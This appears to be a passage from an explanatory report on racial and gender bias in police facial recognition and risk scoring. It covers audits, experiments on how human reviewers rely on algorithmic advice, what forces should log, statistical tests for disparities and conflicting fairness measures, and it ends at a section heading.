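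In August 2026, the ICO published a report on five police forces. The ICO had made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It found weaknesses in areas including senior oversight, staff training, and records of where images came from and who received them. It also told forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

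Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that compliance was better for live search than for retrospective search. This is worrying because forces run thousands of retrospective searches a month, and the public sees much less of them. An officer who receives a live alert can compare it with the person in front of them, but after a retrospective search, an investigator may not meet the suspect until the arrest.

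Essex Police's decision to pause live search shows why a force should check its own system, and do so early. When the auditors arrived in November 2025, the force's published list already contained 77 deployments, the last on 26 August, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

South Wales Police welcomed the ICO's audit as independent assurance. The force told Computer Weekly that face recognition had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and that there had been no false alerts for several years. Computer Weekly noted that the ICO's published summary gave little beyond the priority of each recommendation and the type of search it applied to. An overseer would therefore need the underlying records to check the force's claims.

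Even if alerts were accurate, face searches would still fall more heavily on some groups than others. Bot Mutiny cites figures showing that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom South Wales officers selected for face checks by mobile phone in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population. These figures do not prove discrimination, because the people officers meet on patrol may differ from the resident population, but they do show that people from ethnic minorities are more exposed to any mistakes the app makes.

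### The New York audit

New York's inspector general for the police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a similar review on 17 November 2026. It found that the police department largely complied with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which requires it to publish policies for its surveillance tools, but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. A force can comply with a disclosure law and still make avoidable mistakes, because publishing a policy doesn't ensure that people follow it.

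CaraComp reports that about a third of the 26,000 analyses in 2025, or nearly 9,000, went ahead without a supervisor's review. Investigators also broke department policy by using pictures of high-profile people as stand-ins for suspects. Such a search finds people who look like the celebrity, and the similarity score measures that resemblance. If the celebrity only roughly resembles the suspect, even perfect software could return a strong match to an innocent person.

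The report also included an August 2025 letter in which The Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that police had compared probe images with pictures outside their own photo repository. The department's policy forbids this unless one of three senior officials approves it for a specific case. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the current version of that policy, describes the normal reference database as a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. Searches outside that gallery can include people whom police have never arrested, and an auditor who tests only the official gallery would not learn how often those searches return the wrong person.

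According to the same policy, the department updated the section on disparate impacts in November 2023 to reflect "major improvements" in the technology's accuracy. Those improvements are real, but they do not show that errors affect different groups equally. The inspector general made 17 recommendations, and the department said it was reviewing the report.

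## Experiments on human reviewers

In several of the wrongful arrests and in the British inspection, people skipped or rushed the checks on a face match. Experiments can show how well those checks work when people carry them out, because the researcher knows the right answer or controls what the machine recommends.

Reviewers fail in different ways, with different effects on bias:

- Over-reliance, which includes automation bias, means accepting output that is wrong. It passes the tool's bias on to the person affected.
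- Selective reliance means following the tool when it fits what the reviewer already believes, or applying it more harshly to some groups. It adds the reviewer's bias to the tool's.
- Rejecting good advice, sometimes called algorithm aversion, can undo the benefit of a fair and accurate tool.

### Picking a face from a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated a fraud check at the Australian passport office. An older product from Cognitec, which makes the Police National Database's face matcher, searched more than a million passport photographs for people who looked like each applicant. Participants saw the applicant's picture above eight candidates and had to pick the one who was the same person or say that nobody matched. Half of the sets of eight contained an earlier photograph of the applicant.

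In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45% of adult applicants and 39% of children. The second experiment set a limit of 18 seconds per list and compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport staff who checked such lists as part of their job. The untrained group was right 47.6% of the time and the staff 48.1%. Someone who always answered "nobody" would have scored 50% but never found a match. Staff with more years of service did no better than newcomers.

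Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day comparing faces in detail, scored 69.1%. They missed true matches as often as the other groups but were less likely to pick the wrong person, which is the error that matters most to an innocent person on a candidate list.

The adult photographs were almost ten years apart on average, which makes true matches harder to recognise. But this gap cannot explain the errors on lists without the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that the software made those lists difficult by finding closer look-alikes than a person could find in a small collection. Face search can contaminate a police line-up for the same reason.

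These error rates do not transfer directly to police work, because a police analyst can take longer than 18 seconds and ask a colleague, but often has a worse picture. Reviewers also make mistakes when they see the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

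How often the software is wrong also affects how well people check it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when mismatches made up half of all pairs, but nearly half of them when mismatches made up only 10%. False alerts are rarer still in the Metropolitan Police's live searches, so officers get little practice at recognising one. Retrospective searches may have the opposite problem, because if most candidate lists contain no true match, reviewers may get used to answering "nobody" and overlook real offenders.

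### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at comparing faces than others. Individual passport staff in the 2015 study scored from 20% to 85%. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports similar differences in other tests, where some people are consistently near perfect and others barely do better than chance.

People with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces are called super-recognisers. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them scored 76% on a candidate-list test, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. When the three groups judged single pairs of pictures, they scored 97%, 90% and 82% respectively. The groups were too small to show whether super-recognisers are better than examiners, but both were clearly better than most people.

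In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked both groups to rate pairs of face images on a seven-point scale. Super-recognisers tended to choose the most confident ratings, while examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more. An investigator who receives a "definite" match therefore needs to know who made the judgement and how that person normally uses the word.

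*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) tested people and four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 on the same difficult pairs of face images. The newest algorithm scored above the median examiner. Averaging several examiners' separate ratings gave much better results than relying on one examiner, and combining one examiner with the best algorithm worked better than combining two examiners. In these combinations, the examiner did not see the algorithm's answer first, as a police reviewer usually does.

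### How a stated result shifts judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing an answer affects the one people then give. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the responses of the 343 who had correctly judged two pairs of celebrity faces. Each volunteer rated 12 other pairs. Some saw no label, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, which they believed came from either a computer or another person. Across the experiment, half the labels were right.

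The researchers then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell faces apart from how much similarity they require before accepting a match. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people accept as a match, and F the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly accept. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that people can tell faces apart better. A higher c means that they demand more similarity, much like a higher match threshold in the software.

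| Label | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed c but had no clear effect on d′. People could tell faces apart about as well as before, but a "same person" label made them accept less similar faces as a match. The average effect was modest, at 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, but it could be enough to move an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

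Labels from a person and from a computer had nearly the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. Apparent automation bias may therefore be partly a tendency to go along with any earlier decision. If so, a second police officer who knows the first officer's conclusion is not an independent check.

A wrong answer from a face-matching system can also make people less accurate than no answer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found that people were generally more accurate on pairs of faces that the system had marked as unresolved than on pairs it had labelled wrongly. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm influenced people more when the faces were masked. A cap or hood that hides part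 of a suspect's face could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

### When software is better than the reviewer

The labels in the Maryland experiment were no more accurate than chance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a more realistic system, which was right on 92.3% of face pairs, and told participants its accuracy. The 129 participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, made a decision, learned the system's answer and then decided again.

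The system's answers raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but accepting every answer would have raised it to 92.3%. Participants using the software therefore made almost three times as many errors as the software alone. At least 63% of their errors, calculated from the published totals, were on pairs that the software had judged correctly, so rejecting good advice caused more errors in this experiment than accepting bad advice.

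People also struggled to tell good advice from bad. They switched to the system's answer on 16% of the pairs it got right and 18% of those it got wrong. These shares include pairs where the participant already agreed with the system, so they are only a rough measure. People who were guessing switched far more often than those who felt certain.

Overall accuracy can hide how well reviewers protect innocent suspects. Suppose software is wrong about 8 people in 100, and reviewers correct 4 of those errors but wrongly reject 15 correct results. Accuracy falls from 92% to 81%. If the 4 errors were false matches and the 15 rejected results were true matches, the reviewers have also protected 4 innocent people but lost 15 leads. A police force might reasonably accept that trade, but it can't know it is making it without counting false matches and missed matches separately.

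Mueller and colleagues used software that made no mistakes on their test. They recruited participants from London and matched the ethnic mix of the faces to the city's. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. Participants knew that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs, yet none reached 100% accuracy with its help. The experiment shows that people reject good advice even from an excellent system, but it cannot show whether they would catch the system's rare errors, because the software made none during the test.

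### The other-race effect and shared weaknesses

People generally find it harder to tell apart faces from racial groups they have less experience with, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Similarly, a face matcher trained on few Black faces may treat different Black people's faces as too similar. A reviewer who grew up among mostly White people may therefore be weakest on the same faces as software trained mostly on White faces.

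A second check works best when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people tended to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces that a real algorithm found difficult. This is unsurprising, because people and algorithms both judge how similar two faces look. A reviewer who has only the two photographs is therefore likely to accept the false matches that the software scores highest.

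Suppose software returns a false candidate in 1% of searches for group A and 10% for group B. If reviewers wrongly accept 20% of the false candidates for A and 30% of those for B, they accept the wrong person in 0.2% of searches for A and 3% for B. Review has removed most of the errors for both groups, but B's error rate has risen from 10 times A's to 15 times A's, which a police force would miss if it reported only the fall in errors.

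In the passport experiment, participants were right about 52.3% of non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% of Caucasian ones, which was not the expected pattern. White and colleagues had not set out to test the other-race effect, but they offer a plausible explanation. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more photographs from which to find close look-alikes for Caucasian applicants. The makeup of the database may have outweighed any difficulty reviewers had with unfamiliar groups.

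Choosing reviewers from more varied backgrounds might reduce other-race errors, but it would not necessarily make the reviewers less open to suggestion. In the Maryland experiment, the labels shifted the judgements of volunteers of different races in much the same way.

### Unequal responses to risk scores

A reviewer can introduce bias even if the tool has none. Suppose a reviewer thinks two defendants, one Black and one White, each have a 40% chance of re-arrest, and a tool then rates both at 50%. If the reviewer raises the estimate to 48% for the Black defendant but only 44% for the White one, an audit of the tool's scores would not detect the bias.

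Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found unequal responses of this kind in an online experiment. Participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and some of them saw a risk score. Seeing the score led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White defendants. Their predictions were also less accurate than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. However, the participants were members of the public who read short case descriptions, whereas judges hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

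In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), the same researchers raised a different concern, that seeing a risk score may lead judges to give risk more weight. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the risk of re-arrest against the defendant's liberty, but the score measures only the risk. The judge's decision could therefore become harsher even if the prediction was perfectly accurate.

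Studies of real courts show that judges sometimes depart from risk scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that Kentucky judges changed their bail practice after a 2011 law required them to consider a risk score, but then drifted back towards old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White ones. Because these studies used court records, they could not control everything a judge knew about a defendant, but Albright's result suggests that judges, as well as online volunteers, use scores unequally.

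### Police officers and advice that fits their own view

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock system that predicted how offenders would flee. In scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, the officers chose one of two places to cut off the escape. The researchers had interviewed police to learn which place would seem right to an experienced officer, such as the one near the motorway after a cash-machine robbery. The system recommended either the place that would seem right or the other one.

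Officers trusted the recommendation more when it fitted their professional judgement, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for advice that fitted their judgement and between 4.7 and 5.0 for advice that did not. Officers therefore still trusted the second kind of advice on the whole, and Selten and colleagues overstate the difference when they conclude that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already think.

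Neither place was objectively correct, so the experiment cannot show whether the officers' scepticism was justified. An officer may reject a bad forecast because she knows the area, or a good one because she is prejudiced about it. She is less likely to question a forecast that sends her to a neighbourhood she already considers dangerous. This is a particular problem for predictive policing, because the forecast may be based on records produced by officers with the same beliefs.

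### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's research centre ran a much larger experiment on discriminatory advice, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an earlier task. One third had no AI, one third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and one third had a "generic" tool that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

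The professionals followed the two tools equally often. They slightly favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair tool, and favoured men with the generic tool. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals followed both tools equally often, but only weakly. Even when a tool graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, omits this. Although the reliance was weak, a small push in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the average gender bias.

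Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people used the tools selectively, following the generic tool more when it shared their preferences. Their data support this less well, because people's own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with either tool or with none. The simpler reading is that the professionals had a steady bias of their own and the tool added a second one.

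Reliance was much stronger in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. With no AI recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Some remained vulnerable to the AI's bias even if they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

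The difference between the two experiments' results is probably due largely to their design. The American candidates were equally good, so reviewers could follow the AI to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose. The percentages also measure different things. Together, the experiments suggest that a biased recommendation has the most influence when the reviewer has few other grounds for choosing.

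### When staff overrule faulty scores

The best evidence for human review comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, which could contradict the score.

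Staff can also reduce an algorithm's racial disparities. Over four years of child-welfare screening, the gap between Black and White children in the share of cases selected for investigation was 9% for staff, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. This is strong evidence that reviewers don't always copy or worsen a tool's disparities, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were better, since nobody knows how many children in each group were at risk.

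De-Arteaga's result concerns errors in individual scores caused by a fault. Errors caused by years of unequal reporting are harder to catch, because the family's records may contain the same bias. A call worker can notice that a score is too high for a family with no history of complaints, but not that neighbours have complained about one group more readily than another for a decade.

### What training, time and explanations change

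Experience alone does little to improve face matching, as the results for passport staff showed. Examiners are better, but White and colleagues could not tell whether training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces became examiners. They cite studies in which feedback on answers or working in groups improved accuracy, and others in which recommended training methods had no effect. The evidence is therefore stronger for testing people before giving them the job than for sending everyone on a training course.

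Wilson and colleagues tested whether a brief exercise could reduce bias. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link a race with high or low status. These participants were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes this as a 13% drop in bias, a broader claim than the paper makes. Participants took the test and chose candidates in the same session, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last beyond it.

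In the study by Hua and colleagues, more time slightly improved the accuracy of participants assisted by the system, from 77.6% on pairs they saw for 2 seconds to 79.8% on pairs they saw for 10. With less time, they changed their minds more often but did not accept significantly more of the system's errors. However, the system made only two errors in each condition, too few for a reliable comparison.

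Everyone in that study made an unaided decision before seeing the system's, and accuracy still fell on the pairs that the system got wrong. No comparison group saw the system's answer from the start, so the experiment cannot show how much judging first helped. The recorded first judgements do make it possible to measure how the system influenced people. The gains that Phillips and colleagues found came from averaging separate judgements, without asking anyone to reconsider.

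Explanations have done little to help reviewers. They had no significant effect on trust among the 124 Dutch officers. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 members of the public to choose where to send patrols over eight rounds. An AI assistant suggested a hot spot with no explanation, or with one in words, pictures or both. None of the explanations made people better at following good suggestions and rejecting bad ones. The retired officers trusted the assistant more when it gave both words and pictures, but did not make better decisions. That result is tentative because there were only about three officers for each type of explanation. Twelve members of the public said they just accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

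The form of the software's answer may matter more. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or just a verdict of "match" or "mismatch". But when they saw only the verdict, they leaned towards accepting a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

### How far the findings apply to policing

The face-matching experiments are the closest to police work because the task is nearly the same. Their main weakness is that participants risked nothing and usually had no evidence besides the faces. An experienced detective might be more careful, knowing that a mistake could jail an innocent person, or less careful if an arrest would close the case.

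Hiring and lending differ more from policing. An employer chooses among people who all want the job, while police decide whether to act against someone who may have done nothing, so the 90% figure from the American experiment is not a sound estimate of how often officers would follow a biased forecast. But a recommendation probably also influences close decisions in policing, such as which of two similar streets to patrol. Officers make many such decisions and seldom learn what would have happened if they had patrolled the other street.

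The child-welfare staff corrected the tool because they had information that it lacked. The findings therefore apply best to a detective who can check a facial recognition match against phone records, an alibi or a suspect's height, and much less well to an analyst who sees only a blurred still and a list of faces.

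## Detecting bias in a system in use

An officer who compares one candidate with one probe image may notice that the match is wrong, but cannot tell from that case whether the software is biased, because bias is a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose the software returns a wrong face in 1% of searches for one group and 0.1% for another. An officer who runs 50 searches a year for each group would see a wrong face about once every two years for the first and once every 20 years for the second, too rarely to reveal a pattern. Someone has to combine many officers' cases to find it, which is possible only if the force recorded them.

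### What to log

Police in South Wales and Gwent log the facial recognition searches that officers make with a mobile app. Under Gwent Police's *Policy document for the overt use of operator initiated facial recognition*, which covers both forces, the app records each search's time, place and reason, the databases searched, the similarity score of every candidate, and the officer's description of the person's sex, age and ethnicity. The officer records whether the result was a match and what happened next, such as an arrest. Officers who abandon a search must give a reason, which makes it harder to leave awkward cases out of the record.

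The forces do not keep the probe image, which the app deletes immediately. This protects the person's privacy but prevents auditors from rerunning a disputed search with other software.

Other forces have recorded or shared less. The Justice Gap describes a report on mobile biometric scans, which found that all but eight of the forces that responded either did not collect ethnicity data or refused to provide it. Without that data, nobody outside those forces can check them for bias.

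With a complete log, an overseer can calculate error rates at each stage. These are invented figures for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Person is in the database | 400 | 100 |
| Software returns the right person | 392 (98%) | 98 (98%) |
| Person is not in the database | 600 | 900 |
| Software returns a wrong candidate | 6 (1%) | 27 (3%) |
| Reviewer accepts the wrong candidate | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (1%) |

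The software's false positive identification rate (FPIR) is three times as high for B as for A, and the gap grows to sixfold after human review. An overseer who looked only at the candidates would find a different gap, with wrong faces making up 1.5% of A's candidates and 22% of B's. This is partly because fewer of the people in B's searches were in the database.

The hardest column to fill in records whether the person in the probe image was in the database. Police learn this only if they identify the person, and many cases stay unsolved. The log therefore needs a separate entry for "unknown", since counting every unchallenged match as correct would hide errors that nobody investigated. In retrospective search, the log should also record the candidate's group as well as that of the person in the probe image, because a false match mainly harms the candidate.

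### How many searches are enough

Suppose an overseer checks 200 searches for White people and 200 for Black people, none of whom are in the database. At the rates the National Physical Laboratory measured for the Police National Database software, which were 0.04% and 5.5% at a threshold of 0.8, the expected number of false alerts would be:

| Threshold | White people | Black people |
| --- | --- | --- |
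| 0.75 | 5 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.8, the overseer would almost certainly notice the difference. At 0.85, where the measured rates were 0.0% and 0.6%, the overseer would see no false alerts for either group about 30% of the time, and one or two false alerts would not prove that the rates differ.

If the two groups had equal false-alert rates, each false alert would be as likely to fall in one group as in the other. Five in one group and none in the other would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but six and none would reach it. To have an 80% chance of seeing six or more when the true rate is 0.6%, the overseer needs about 1,300 searches per group. The laboratory ran 3,914 such searches in total and still judged the difference at 0.85 not statistically significant. It had only 401 volunteers, and an overseer learns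 less from ten searches for one person than from one search for each of ten people.

Even if n independent searches produce no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For example, finding no errors in 200 searches is consistent with an error rate of 1.5%.

When errors are too rare to count at the threshold police use, testers can use a lower one. This can reveal a gap between groups, but not its size at the police threshold. In the laboratory's results, the error rate for Black people was about 4 times the rate for White people at a threshold of 0.7, 10 times at 0.75 and well over 100 times at 0.8. The last multiple is unreliable because the White rate was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, as would result from an error on a single volunteer.

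### Nine errors in Western Australia

The Western Australia Police Force tested live facial recognition for five months in 2026. Its *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts, 122 arrests and 9 incorrect alerts. The force calculates an error rate of 0.00065% and says this reflects "a high level of system accuracy".

Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. The arithmetic is correct, but police divided the nine false alerts by the number of people who passed the camera. Dividing by the 292 alerts gives the risk that officers responding to an alert had the wrong person, which was 3.1%, or about one in 32. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said nobody was arrested because of the nine false alerts and nobody complained,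 although each led to an interaction with an officer.

Neither rate shows whether the errors were spread evenly across groups. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the people scanned and accounts for two of the nine errors. Its error rate is then more than five times everyone else's, but two or more errors would fall in that group by chance about once in 14 trials. If the group accounts for three errors, its rate is more than nine times everyone else's, and three or more would occur by chance only about once in 120 trials. A single alert could therefore change the conclusion, even though the overall error rate is 0.00065% in both cases.

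The Western Australia Police Force's trial page gives no breakdown by ethnicity. In its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), the force had promised to monitor the alert list, alerts, arrests and complaints by ethnicity, and it is now carrying out an internal evaluation. Even with those figures, it could not calculate false alerts per person scanned for each group, because the system deleted the faces of people who triggered no alert. Observers could have estimated how many people were scanned in each group by counting passers-by of each apparent ethnicity during sample periods, without storing any faces.

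The totals also leave out misses. A system that never recognised wanted people from one group would produce no incorrect alerts for those people, and would look very accurate.

Smaller trials provide even less evidence about error rates for individual groups. The British government tried live face search at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 and counted no incorrect alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. This is good evidence that the overall rate of incorrect alerts was below the 0.1% target. But if 300 of the faces belonged to one group, that group's true rate could still have been as high as 1%.

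### Choosing a benchmark

An overseer can also ask whom police choose to scan. Here the difficulty is less often the number of cases than what to compare them with. Take the South Wales phone checks, 24% of which were of people from ethnic minorities. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), so the true long-run share could plausibly be from about 19% to 29%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between 24% and either of two benchmarks:

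- People from ethnic minorities make up about 7% of residents. By this measure, they were about four times as likely as White people to be scanned. The comparison assumes that all residents are equally likely to meet an officer who has a good reason to check their identity, and it ignores visitors to Cardiff and Swansea.
- They make up 11% of people arrested. By this measure, the number of scans per arrest was about 2.6 times as high for ethnic minorities as for White people. The comparison assumes that arrests reflect legitimate grounds for suspicion, and that scans should follow the same pattern.

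The second benchmark can hide bias as well as correct for other causes, though it looks fairer to the police. Cardiff University's *Racial disparity in Welsh arrests revealed by new data* puts the arrest rate for Black people in 2020/21 at 53 per 1,000 in Wales and 29 per 1,000 in England. If part of that difference comes from how Welsh police choose whom to arrest, a scan rate that matched arrests would contain the same bias and still pass the test. Here the scans did not match arrests either, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

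Arrests are also the wrong comparison for some of the scans. More than half were of people whom officers suspected of committing a crime, being unlawfully at large or breaching bail, but about one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the app about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died. An overseer should separate the scans by purpose before making any comparison.

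A better benchmark would be everyone whose identity officers needed to check. The policy tells officers to try ordinary methods first, such as asking for a name. An overseer could therefore take people stopped for similar reasons and compare how often officers went on to scan those in each group. This would still miss any bias in the decision to stop someone.

South Wales Police accepted that the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality", but added that the number of searches is small and that each depends on the circumstances and is supervised. A supervisor who reviews the scans one by one could find a good reason for each and still miss the pattern, because the log doesn't include the people officers decided not to scan.

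### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with complete records, an overseer has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. The score was wrong about equally often for Black and White defendants, but in different ways. Among those who did not reoffend, it had flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of White defendants. It also gave low scores more often to White defendants who went on to reoffend than to Black defendants who did.

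Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it objected that these error rates ignore the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. It preferred to test whether a high-risk label is correct equally often for both groups, which it calls predictive parity.

Both tests sound reasonable, but a tool usually cannot pass both. Suppose that, in each of two groups, 60% of the people the tool flags go on to reoffend (its precision), and it flags 60% of those who reoffend (its detection rate). The base rates are 50% and 20%:

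| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Nobody has to treat the groups differently for this to happen. With base rate b, precision P and detection rate D, the false positive rate must be

D × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P

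so if P and D are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives. To reduce A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its precision at 60%, the tool could flag only 75 of the 500 people who reoffend, which is a detection rate of 15%. Keeping the detection rate at 60% instead would mean raising A's precision to 86%, and a flag would then be more trustworthy for A than for B. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

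Which measure to use therefore depends on what the tool is for. A judge reading one score wants to know how often scores like it are right. A person who will not reoffend cares about the risk of being flagged anyway, and that risk deserves more weight when a flag can lead to jail. If an overseer publishes the counts as well as the chosen measure, others can apply a different one.

Equivant's reply also took the base rates as given, although in Broward County they were based on records of new charges and arrests, not on all crimes committed. Suppose that half of each group in the table actually reoffends, but police record all 500 reoffenders in A and only 200 of the 500 in B. Then 300 of the 800 people in B with no recorded reoffence did reoffend. Any number of the 80 apparent false positives could be among those 300, so the true false positive rate for B could be anywhere from 0% to 16%.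 The true detection rate for B would be between 24% and 40%, not the recorded 60%. Equalising the recorded rates could therefore widen the gap between the true rates.

Mistakes in preparing the data also affect some measures more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in the journalists' processing had raised the two-year reoffending rate in their file from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, but it changed the share of flags that were correct. The central finding of Angwin and colleagues therefore still held after the correction.

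### Hit rates and their flaw

A hit-rate test compares how often police action succeeds for each group, for example by measuring the share of searched drivers who are carrying drugs. It doesn't need a benchmark population. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of other drivers, officers may be searching Black drivers on weaker grounds.

Comparing hit rates can mislead because a hit rate is an average over everyone scanned, while bias shows in the borderline cases. Suppose officers scan anyone who seems to have at least a 20% chance of being wanted, whatever the person's group. In group A, they scan 100 people with a 20% chance and 100 with an 80% chance, so half of the scans succeed. In group B, they scan 300 people with a 20% chance and 100 with an 80% chance, so only 35% succeed. The officers applied the same standard to both groups, but the lower hit rate makes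 them look biased against B.

It is just as easy to miss real bias, because hit rates can be equal even if officers require a 20% chance of a hit before scanning someone in A but only 10% in B. Both hit rates would be 30%, for example, if officers scanned 200 people in A with a 20% chance and 100 with a 50% chance, and 100 people in B with a 10% chance and 100 with a 50% chance. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

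Face alerts have the same weakness. In a legal challenge to live face search in South Wales, police officer Dominic Edgell analysed 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) reports his finding that 64 of the 188 alerts for men were correct (34%), compared with 18 of the 102 for women (18%).

Software that treated men and women identically could have produced this gap. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women who are not on the watchlist walk past, and 1% of each group trigger a false alert. If 50 wanted men and 20 wanted women also pass and the software recognises them all, 33% of the alerts for men and 17% of those for women are correct. The percentages differ only because more wanted men than wanted women passed. In the real case, many of the false alerts for women involved the same two people, whose faces the supplier considered unusually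 easy to match. An overseer who finds a gap should check whether a few people account for many of the false alerts before concluding that the software treats a whole group differently.

Edgell found no sign of ethnic bias because "white north European" people accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. That leaves only about five alerts for everyone else, far too few to support a conclusion. The judges objected mainly that he did not know the sex or ethnicity of the people who walked past without an alert.

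### Seeded searches and victim surveys

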